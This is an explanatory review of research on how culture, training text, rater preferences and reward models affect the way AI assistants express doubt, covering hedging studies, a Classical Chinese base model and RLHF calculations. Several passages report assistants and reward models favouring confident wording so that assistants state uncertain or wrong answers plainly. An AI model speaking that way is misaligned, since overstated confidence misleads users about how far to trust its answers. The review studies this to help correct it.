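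Later studies of accountants and accounting students differ on whether culture affects how people read expressions of likelihood. In a follow-up, Doupnik found that German accountants usually read them more conservatively than Americans did, including "probable" in a variety of accounting contexts. Mohd Salleh, Gardner and colleagues compared how native Chinese and native English speakers studying accounting at UK universities read ten such expressions in English. Native culture and language did not significantly explain the differences in their readings. Their shared training may have replaced the conventions they grew up with, or Chinese students who choose to study in Britain may already read English words much as British students do.

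In the largest comparison, published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, what sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) meant. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Readers everywhere tended to give numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Part of this was to be expected, because someone who misjudges a phrase that means 90–100% has almost no room to err upwards. But the pattern was very similar across languages, which suggests a general human tendency more than a cultural norm.

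Readers' interpretations matched the panel's definitions more often when the sentences gave a numerical range beside the words. The share that matched doubled for the most extreme phrases, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the range also brought interpretations from different countries and languages closer together. In a proposal to the panel, Budescu (2016) recommended letting authors narrow the range where the data allow it, for example from a default of 60–85% for "likely" to 65–75%.

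Despite the similarity between countries, Chinese readers have departed much further from the panel's definitions than British readers, and have varied more among themselves. Readers who agree on the probability a word expresses may still disagree about whether a competent speaker should have used it.

### Why people believe confident speakers

According to Ulmer and colleagues, listeners judge information by how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is. Confidence is one of the easiest signs of reliability to notice, even for a listener who can't judge the content. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of assuming that a confident speaker is well informed. This rule of thumb is often sensible because people's confidence tends to rise with their knowledge, as Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) point out in *Children's understanding of when a person's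 confidence and hesitancy is a cue*.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge misleads people when a speaker is overconfident. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of how likely various shares were to rise. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the better calibrated one and to think that adviser knew more. They were treating extreme probabilities as a sign of expertise, even though it takes no expertise to state one.

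Tenney and colleagues tested how learning the truth affects which speaker listeners believe. In one experiment, described by Birch and colleagues, two witnesses disagreed about who had hit a ball through a window. Both said they knew it was sunny. One also said she knew the ball was red, while the other thought it was "maybe" blue. Adults and children aged five and six were more likely to believe the witness who had been sure of everything. The researchers then revealed that it had been sunny but the ball was white, so both witnesses had been wrong about its colour. The adults now favoured the account of the witness who had been unsure of the colour, while the children continued to believe the other witness.

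In a further experiment, adults who had to do a mentally demanding task at the same time also still believed the more confident witness. So listeners need both the facts and enough attention to use them in order to penalize overconfidence. A rater in a hurry may miss it even when he or she has the facts.

Listeners may also not check whether a confident speaker is accurate. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that participants gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings when they could see how accurate the advisers had been. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential regardless of accuracy. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident, which made them less likely to discover that the confidence was misplaced.

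### What children make of hesitation

Experiments with children show how people learn to discount confidence. Birch and colleagues showed 502 children aged three to twelve videos of two women naming the animal pictured inside a box. One was always confident ("It's a rabbit for sure!") and the other always hesitant. For half the children, both women had looked inside the boxes, so confidence was justified. For the rest, neither woman had looked, and the experimenter told the children that both answers were wrong.

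When both women had looked inside the box, the odds that a child called the confident one smarter were about 2.5 to 1, compared with little better than even when neither had looked. Children treated the two situations differently from about the age of five, and older children increasingly thought the hesitant woman was smarter when neither had looked. The effect on whom they wanted to learn from was much smaller. At five and six, children chose the confident woman in 57% of trials if she had looked and 48% if she had not. The children's judgement of who was smarter also depended on which actress played the confident part, about as much as on whether she had seen inside the box.

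The children found unjustified confidence easier to recognize than justified hesitation. In a second experiment, both women were confident but only one had looked. Children as young as four preferred to learn from the one who had looked, though the group as a whole did so in only 58% of trials. In a third, both women were hesitant, and even children of seven and eight didn't consider which of them had good reason to be.

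Children seem to start giving speakers credit for admitting ignorance even later. Birch and colleagues describe an experiment by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil in which one person gave an exact number, in the hundreds of trillions, for the leaves on all the trees in the world, and another said nobody could answer the question precisely. Only children older than nine chose the person who admitted ignorance as the better expert. Even they may have been rejecting an absurd number rather than giving credit for an honest "I don't know". An assistant that declines to answer relies on users to value that honesty, which people appear to find harder.

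### When the listener is unsure

The effect of a confident speaker also depends on how sure the listener is. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) reports two experiments with 203 and 213 participants in the United States. In one, people estimated how many animals were in a picture they had seen briefly. In the other, they predicted how each of 20 states would vote in the 2020 presidential election. Participants rated their confidence, saw another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could then revise their own estimate.

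The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the other estimate:

*s* = (second estimate − first estimate) / (other person's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 50 animals, sees a guess of 70 and changes to 60. They have moved halfway to the other guess, so *s* is 0.5. Ignoring the other guess gives 0 and copying it gives 1. If two people are equally likely to be right, the best strategy is usually to average their estimates. Participants generally gave their own opinions too much weight, moving only 0.37 of the way in the animal experiment and 0.30 in the election experiment.

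A confident peer had the most influence on people who were unsure of themselves. In the animal experiment, the peer's high confidence increased how far participants moved toward the peer's answer by 0.12 when their own confidence was low and by 0.05 when it was high. In the election experiment, the increases were 0.08 and 0.05. Unsure participants who saw a confident peer in the animal experiment moved 0.50 of the way, which amounts to averaging the two answers, as recommended. The peer's confidence therefore corrected the typical participant's tendency to listen too little without making them gullible, and would have done harm mainly where it was unjustified. People often consult an AI assistant because they are unsure, so its tone may affect them more than it would an expert.

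Gradassi and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate their peers were until the end, so the participants were in a similar position to a rater who can't check an answer. However, the peers stated their confidence as a rating, so the results don't show how much less participants would have believed a speaker who politely said "I think."

### Comparing listeners from different cultures

Most of these experiments used North American participants, so they can't show whether people in other cultures like confident speakers as much. To test the cultural claim, researchers most need an experiment in which people from two cultures hear the same answers with and without hedges and say whom they would believe.

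Filipović and colleagues recruited 26 people in Japan who spoke only Japanese, 21 in the United Kingdom who spoke only English, and 29 in the United Kingdom who spoke both. Participants read short witness statements in Japanese or English and rated how certain the speaker was, from 1 (very uncertain) to 5 (very certain). In every group, plain statements averaged above 3. Statements with an evidential ending, or with an English phrase such as "seemed to", averaged slightly below 3. The groups did not differ reliably in their overall ratings or in how much these markers lowered them.

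In every group, 22% to 32% of the ratings for marked statements were still 4 or 5. Filipović and colleagues suggest that the readers who gave these ratings took the markers as courtesy or a habit of speech. If so, readers outside Japan also discount polite hedges. The researchers predict that German and Russian speakers, who are less often indirect to be polite, would treat the same phrases as clearer signs of doubt, but they did not test this.

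A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. The comparison between *yoo* and *rashii* also rests on only a handful of sentences, and one of the supposedly unmarked statements began "I heard that", which identifies its source. More importantly, participants rated how certain the speaker was, not whether they believed the speaker. A Japanese reader and a British reader might both rate a witness's certainty 3 out of 5, but only one of them might think less of the witness. Rathi and colleagues did find that people discounted hedges in an AI's answers more readily in Japanese than in English.

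Research on Turkish, which also has evidential endings, gives some evidence that listeners respond to such markers differently across languages. In an experiment by Tosun, Vaid and Geraci that Filipović and colleagues cite, Turkish speakers tended to disregard second-hand information and remembered it less well, whereas English speakers did not tend to disregard it. This is closer to a difference in how much listeners believe a speaker, although it concerns the source of the information and not how confident or modest the speaker sounded.

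Filipović and colleagues describe courtroom research by Berk-Seligson in which hedges such as "sort of" and "I guess" made a witness seem less competent, truthful and trustworthy. Interpreters often drop these phrases or add new ones because they concentrate on the main content. A witness who hedged out of courtesy in one language may therefore sound evasive or unusually sure in another, and the jury cannot know that the interpreter changed the tone.

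## Models trained on a single body of text

Raters influence how an assistant expresses doubt, so researchers can study base models to see what pretraining passes on before that influence. The simplest case is a base model trained on text from one language and one tradition. Chen and colleagues trained such a model on Classical Chinese, the written standard in China for about two thousand years, and compared it with existing English and Japanese models.

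### Real and invented history in Classical Chinese

The model is tiny compared with today's assistants, with 318 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it on 1.56 billion tokens, the characters and short strings it processes as units. Most of the text came from a digital library of 15,687 works, including dynastic histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras and medical books. The researchers added about 345,000 poems and parts of a long chronicle, and removed all Latin letters and Arabic numerals. They did not train the model on example answers or human feedback.

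They first checked whether the model treated real and invented history differently, using perplexity, which is often described as a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/10, its perplexity on that text is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on three groups of 92 short statements.

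| Statement | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | Emperor Taizong orders the conquest of the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real event with an invented detail | Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Each complete statement about a real event occurred at most once in the training text, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded historical facts as well as grammar. But parts of these statements were more common. The phrase about Huo Qubing and Longxi appears 40 times, while the phrase for conquering the Arabs never appears, so some of the difference in perplexity may come from familiar wording.

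Wording can greatly affect perplexity scores. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance at picking out authentic historical passages, because they assign higher probability to modern phrasing. In the two smallest Japanese models that Chen and colleagues tested, perplexity was higher for real history than for invented history. It is safest to treat perplexity as a measure of how familiar a text is, which often but not always corresponds to whether it is true.

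### The foolish minister

The researchers then generated 30 to 50 answers to each of a set of questions and counted phrases that mark doubt, such as "do not know", "have not heard" and "some say". These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones, such as what the internet is. If the phrases expressed doubt, they should have been more common in answers to unfamiliar questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found something closer to that expected pattern in other language models, which hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

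Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the court officials' polite formula, "this foolish minister does not know", which the model learned as part of the opening of answers to familiar kinds of question. A question about Bitcoin doesn't fit any of these kinds, and the model answered it with an account of the jade that feudal lords presented to the king. It described the internet in the language of a Qing dynasty regulation on manufacturing. On this reading, the model learned the formula in pretraining as a courtesy, without learning to connect it to not knowing the answer.

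The explanation is plausible, but a keyword count can't confirm it. In Classical Chinese, "do not know" needs no subject, so the count may include statements about other people, such as a general who did not know the road. Counting the humility formulas separately would show whether they account for the difference.

The difference itself is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues, who call the result suggestive, compared the two rates across seven snapshots of the model from a single training run (*p* = 0.023). Successive snapshots resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than seven separately trained models would.

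There is stronger evidence that hedging did not grow along with knowledge. During training, the rate of hedging on unfamiliar questions moved between about 2% and 8% without rising overall. Meanwhile, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, though this was measured on only three events of each kind.

### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2, a family of English base models from OpenAI, and on Japanese base models from the company rinna. They asked 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions in English, but only five of each in Japanese, and generated 30 answers per question.

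| Model | Parameters | Doubt markers, familiar questions | Doubt markers, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.7% | 0.7% |
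| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

None of the English or Japanese models hedged significantly more on one kind of question than on the other. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was about 2.5 times as high on invented events as on real ones, yet it continued a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people". However, the researchers measured perplexity and doubt markers on different prompts, so the results don't show whether a model hedged about the statements for which its perplexity was high.

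The Japanese rates look surprisingly low. Each 0.7% is one answer out of 150, and the English rate of roughly 4% would give about six. In Trent's research, described earlier, Japanese speakers marked second-hand information about twice as often as English speakers, so a model that had learned this habit should hedge more than GPT-2. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to Wikipedia, because flat statements are much more typical of an encyclopaedia.

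Wikipedia was only part of the training text, though. *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* (Sawada, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the company's own description of the models, also lists CC-100 and mC4, two large collections of ordinary web pages. An encyclopaedic style may still have dominated, but the sources alone don't establish that.

The count may also have missed the Japanese way of marking doubt. Chen and colleagues translate one sample output as a flat claim that the sixteenth-century warlord Oda Nobunaga used mobile phones to command in battle. The Japanese sentence ends in *to iu*, so a closer translation is "he is said to have used" them. Five of the 24 Japanese samples contain such hearsay wording, and the rates would probably have been well above zero if the keyword list had included it. Hearsay wording doesn't always express doubt, but it is one of the conventions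 that distinguish Japanese from English. The low rates therefore show a lack of phrases like "I don't know", and the models may still have learned some Japanese conventions.

### Genre, period and culture

The three bodies of text differ in content as well as language. The Chinese text consists largely of histories, scriptures and medical books, the English text of web pages that Reddit users linked to, and the Japanese text of an encyclopaedia and web pages. Any of these differences could affect how often a model hedges. *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes register, the variety of language people use in a particular situation, as one of the most important predictors of how language varies, and reports that the register of the training text affects a model's performance. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to match the registers, for example by training one model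 on Chinese court records and another on English ones from the same period.

Even a collection in a single language may not represent a single culture. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained another Classical Chinese model, partly on the same digital library, and tried to keep only works composed before 1840. Sorting the books by dynasty let in thousands of references to later emperors' reigns. After a much stricter selection, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Chen and colleagues did not date their texts, so their model's hedges come from many centuries of writing, mostly by an educated elite. These hedges are poor evidence of how Chinese people express doubt today.

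Chen and colleagues claim that the conventions of the training text "entirely" determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. Their data don't support so strong a claim. All four GPT-2 models learned from the same text, yet they expressed uncertainty on 2.7% to 5.7% of familiar questions, depending on the model. Either this variation is due to chance, in which case the test is too imprecise to rule out other influences, or something besides the text matters, perhaps the size of the model.

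The researchers also never changed only the text, for example by deleting the courtiers' formulas and retraining the model, which would have taken about ten hours on a single graphics card. Outsiders can't easily check the counts because, according to Liu, the trained model is not available. The paper is a preprint, and all seven authors work for one company, Eaglewood Japan. The results better support a weaker claim, that base models copy ways of expressing doubt from their training text, but the small models tested so far don't reliably use them when a question is unfamiliar.

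### Certainty on question-and-answer forums

Other evidence that models copy conventions without their usual meaning comes from forums. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and let models complete the answer. The version of GPT-3 studied most closely, a base model much larger than GPT-2, was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". For GPT-4, the gap between expressions of doubt and certainty on those questions was only about three percentage points.

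To explain this, Zhou and colleagues searched the posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, in a public collection of training text called the Pile.

| Expressions per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Doubt, such as "It could be" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help used expressions of certainty more than twice as often as people offering it. They wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", which implies that they hadn't found it. Those who answered often used "I think" to make a correction more polite. A model trained on such posts could learn to associate "I'm sure" with someone who doesn't have the answer, and so be less likely to follow the phrase with a correct answer.

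The percentage "100%" is similarly misleading. In a sample of 100 posts containing it, 44 negated it, as in "not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

Zhou and colleagues found that an expression's perplexity was unrelated to accuracy, so the less accurate expressions weren't simply rarer or stranger. But they did not test their explanation by training a model without the forum posts. The counts of "I'm sure" also don't directly explain the biggest losses in accuracy, which came after phrases that presuppose the answer is true, such as "We realize it's".

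If forums influence how assistants answer, they should make assistants more hesitant, because answers on Stack Exchange contained about four times as many of the chosen expressions of doubt as of certainty. An assistant that answers mostly in plain statements is therefore not copying this genre. It could be copying encyclopaedias or news reports, or it could have lost the habit of expressing doubt during later training. The forum posts are also evidence against treating English-language text as a single source of confident speech, because people writing in English on the same websites used these expressions differently when asking than when answering.

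### Larger models

Chen and colleagues think models with more than seven billion parameters are unlikely to behave differently, but this is a guess, because their largest model has 1.56 billion. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model gave text about events after 1913 a lower probability than text about earlier events, but the researchers measured knowledge and did not count hedges.

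Their model would suit such a count. Almost 98% of its training text comes from one collection of digitized library books, but the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Researchers could prompt it in the style of each and see whether its hedging changes with the genre. Unlike the Classical Chinese model, it is publicly available.

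In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) provide more direct evidence about where larger models learn to state confidence, although they studied assistants and confidence stated as percentages. They had models answer about 4,800 questions and state the probability that each answer was right. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts about the same subject and ten that resembled the request for a probability. They then estimated each text's influence on the stated probability by comparing how training on the text would change the model with how training on the model's own reply would change it.

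For OLMo2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, texts about the subject had more influence than texts about confidence 1.42 times as often as the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the ratio was only 0.78, so the larger model's stated confidence often depended more on general talk about confidence than on text about the question. Xia and colleagues caution that individual estimates of influence can be noisy. Still, the result makes it less likely that increasing size alone would correct the behavior that Chen and colleagues found in their small model.

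### English habits in other languages

Most assistants learn from many languages, but in very unequal amounts. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, note that, according to Meta, only 8% of Llama 3.1's training text was in languages other than English. They asked this and other models to describe 3,722 topics in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with Wikipedia articles by native speakers on the same topics. Using the same genre in every language avoided the main problem with the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

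Llama 3.1's sentence structure in Chinese was closer to human-written English than to human-written Chinese. In samples of equal size, one common pattern for passive sentences occurred 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. English sentence patterns can evidently carry over even when the model writes grammatical Chinese.

The share of English in the training text is only part of the explanation. Qwen2, developed by a Chinese company, probably learned from more Chinese text than Llama 3.1 but wrote less natural Chinese. Guo and colleagues suspect that its developers used too much text generated by other models. Even a model pretrained entirely on Japanese text could learn English habits from translated data when it is trained to follow instructions. Sawada and colleagues, for example, trained the instruction-following versions of rinna's models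 on Japanese translations of English datasets.

Guo and colleagues studied grammar and vocabulary, such as a preference for passive sentences, rather than norms of trustworthiness. Hedges may carry over from one language to another in the same way, as they do among English speakers who learn Japanese, but they may be easier to change than grammar. Later training can weaken even the grammatical habits. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 to prefer original Chinese answers to versions that a model had paraphrased or translated into English and back. The gap between Llama's sentence structure and that of native writers shrank by more than a fifth when it answered questions, but hardly at all when it wrote essays.

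## What preference data and reward models reward

Developers can change how often a model hedges without intending to. If raters choose plain answers slightly more often than hedged ones, the reward model learns to score plain answers higher, and reinforcement learning can turn that difference into a strong tendency to answer without hedging. The raters' preference could come from a cultural norm or from several other causes, and its effect on training would be the same.

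### From a slight preference to a habit

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes as standard in the field. Every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

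If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the gap *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing). Answers with equal scores therefore each win half the time.

Suppose 100 raters compare "It opened in 1869" with "I think it opened in 1869", and 60 choose the version without "I think". Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With enough comparisons like this, the version without "I think" should end up scoring about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of the 60-to-40 odds.

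In reinforcement learning, the assistant then earns the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty stops it from drifting into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, and a number called β sets how heavy the penalty is. At the best trade-off, a slightly larger share of plain answers would gain exactly as much reward as it would cost in penalty. Solving for that point gives:

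new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the plain version by exp(gap / β). With a gap of ln 1.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that hedged half the time before training would hedge about 1.7% of the time afterwards.

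| Raters who choose the plain version | Hedged answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |

At β = 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. At lower values, it hedges far less often than the raters chose the hedged version, even in the last row, where 40% of them did.

The same effect can override a minority's preference. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a community that favours the plain version 60 to 40, and 20% to one that favours the hedged version by the same margin. Together they choose the plain version 56% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the assistant hedges in about 8% of its answers. If each community had its own assistant, trained only on its choices, the two assistants would hedge in about 21% of answers overall.

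This idealized calculation assumes that the two versions differ only in the hedge, that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum, whereas developers may stop earlier. The β of 0.1 is only illustrative, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The calculation also applies the same gap to every question. If raters marked down "I think" only when the date was right, an assistant could learn to hedge selectively, which would make its hedges more informative.

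### Fewer hedges, but no liking for boosters

The original evidence that preference training discourages hedges comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, a model trained on example answers, and a model that had also gone through RLHF. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with instructions such as "provide your certainty level". The first two used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version used more boosters than hedges. The same reversal appeared between Llama 2's base models and its chat models. The chat models had been trained on example answers as well as with RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to RLHF in particular, and even there OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

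This result is evidence against the simplest cultural explanation, that models copy confident speech from English text. The base models tended to use hedges, much like the research articles Hyland counted and the answers on Stack Exchange. If English-speaking culture made these assistants sound sure, it probably did so through the raters or developers rather than pretraining.

The researchers also gave nine publicly available assistants from 2023 the same kind of questions and instructions. On average, 20% of their responses contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The assistants were badly overconfident, but their hedged answers were still less likely to be right than their boosted ones. A rater who marked down hedged answers would therefore often have chosen the better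 answer, even without disliking expressions of doubt.

The researchers tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of wording a reply. Plain wording averaged 4.03, wording with a booster 0.82, and wording with a hedge −1.86. Taken literally, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time.

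Nothing so lopsided appears in the choices from which the reward model learned. The researchers searched four preference datasets for hedges and boosters:

| | In chosen texts | In rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedged texts won 9% less often than the plain texts they competed against. If this means 52 wins to 48, the calculation above would still leave hedging in 31% of answers at β = 0.1, down from half. The reward model evidently penalized hedges much more than the raters did, possibly because short replies about capitals look little like the long answers and summaries in its training data. The title of one of the datasets also begins with "Synthetic", so some of the choices may not have come from people.

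Raters preferred plain texts to texts with boosters by 9%, the same margin by which they preferred plain texts to texts with hedges. The confidence heuristic described earlier would predict that boosters do best, because "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" sounds at least as sure as "It's Nouakchott". The raters seem instead to have favoured answers without any comment on certainty. *BiasReducer* (2026), a study of reward models, lists a liking for assertive language and a reaction to hedging as separate biases.

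An assistant that learned from these choices would mostly stop mentioning doubt, without adding boosters such as "definitely". Counting boosters alone would therefore not detect the resulting overconfidence. Readers may also prefer plain answers for several reasons other than culture. Plain answers are shorter, and a booster may make readers wonder why the speaker needed to insist.

The margins need cautious interpretation. Texts with boosters beat texts with hedges by 8%. If wording alone decided the outcome and each kind of wording had a single score, plain texts would beat hedged texts by roughly 17%, the sum of the gap between plain and boosted texts and the gap between boosted and hedged texts. The measured gap was 9%. The texts in each pair also differed in content, so hedged texts may have lost for reasons unrelated to the hedge.

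### The same answer with different confidence

Preference data record which answer raters preferred but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only how sure it sounds.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, drawing high scores from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Adding a low score to the better answer and a high score to the worse one often made the reward models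 prefer the worse answer.

Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants before and after preference training, asking them to answer questions that require common sense and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before this training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. One assistant had learned from a separate reward model and the other directly from the pairs of answers, by a method called direct preference optimization, so the pattern does not depend on a separate reward model.

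Raters probably did not pass this norm on directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so raters had probably never compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2". The reward models must have generalized from something else they had learned, perhaps a penalty on verbal hedges or an association between high numbers and quality, as in product reviews.

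Leng and colleagues also tried two repairs. One gave the reward model further training, so that high confidence raised the score of a chosen answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. The other left the reward model alone and changed the reward during reinforcement learning:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0. A good answer with a reward of 1 then receives 1.8 at 90% stated confidence and 0.2 at 10%. A poor answer with a reward of −1 receives −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. The assistant therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones.

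Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in these experiments, though it generally improved accuracy. Both methods improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first method cut one model's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither method needed new raters, so changing the calculation removed part of the overconfidence without changing the human judgements. However, both methods treat an answer as "good" if raters preferred it or the reward model scored it highly, and such answers are not always correct.

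### Reward models in 2026

Two years later, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer reward models still penalized verbal hedges. The five reward models tested included the older OpenAssistant model and the leader on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The questions came from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared once after "The answer is" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

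Fein and colleagues did not expect a good reward model to treat the two forms alike. In their view, the ranking should be:

1. a correct answer without the hedge
2. a correct answer with the hedge
3. a wrong answer with the hedge
4. a wrong answer without the hedge

All five models broke this order by scoring wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Their accuracy in choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer contained the hedge. Since the answer itself did not change, this is much better evidence of a penalty for expressing doubt than the counts in *Relying on the Unreliable*. But "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is a strong and rather long hedge, so the result may not apply to a light "I think", which many readers take as courtesy.

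The repair works inside the reward model. As a reward model processes an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, which amounts to a point in a space with many dimensions. Fein and colleagues averaged the points for hedged answers, did the same for unhedged ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before the model calculated its score:

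corrected point = point − α × (component along the direction) × (direction)

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. The models then penalized hedges much less. They scored the unhedged answer higher on questions where they had picked the correct answer, and the hedged answer higher where they had picked a wrong one. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. If the penalty on hedging were closely tied to the other qualities raters value, removing the component should have lowered accuracy.

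The method was less reliable for explicit confidence labels ("low", "medium" or "high"). Fein and colleagues measured how closely the highest-scoring label matched whether the model had picked the right answer, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Full correction raised the figure from 0.182 to 0.386 for one model and lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. The second model's response to confidence labels evidently contained useful information about accuracy.

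Reward models distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the label scores of the better ones are related to accuracy. This weighs against the strongest philosophical criticism of RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF has the character of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true, because it rewards users' satisfaction and gives truth no weight. It would be fairer to say that RLHF gives truth too little weight.

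DeVilling is more convincing on wording. He points out that an assistant with perfectly calibrated internal confidence still misleads users if it states uncertain answers as plainly as certain ones.

Fein and colleagues did not examine whether assistants trained with these reward models inherit the penalty on hedges. The starting model, the choice of training questions and the value of β could all strengthen or weaken the effect. The comparisons in *Relying on the Unreliable* and by Leng and colleagues make it likely that assistants inherit some of the bias, but those comparisons used older and mostly smaller models.

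Correcting one bias may also worsen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixes for a single feature tend to shift training pressure onto related features. It also cites research in which models wrote longer answers when unsure because they added hedges and qualifications. Developers have worked hard to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalize verbose correct answers. An assistant trained to be brief could lose hedges along with padding, even if no rater objected to the hedges.

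### Raters who cannot check or have not decided

Raters may also prefer confident answers because confidence hides mistakes. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Hosking and colleagues found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. The effect appeared both when the researchers made answers more assertive and when they measured how assertive existing answers were. A rater who values accuracy most could therefore still reward a confident mistake. Better fact-checking would remedy this, while changing raters' attitude to doubt would achieve little.

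*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters tend to skip the later part of answers, especially those they reject. A hedge in the first few words may therefore count against an answer more than a warning at the end. If so, training would encourage assistants to open with an unqualified claim and put caveats in the last paragraph, where users may also skip them.

Some choices may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings are improvised or nearly random, as survey researchers have long found with political opinions. They searched two public collections of ratings on a 100-point scale for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving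 it 10, 50 and 100.

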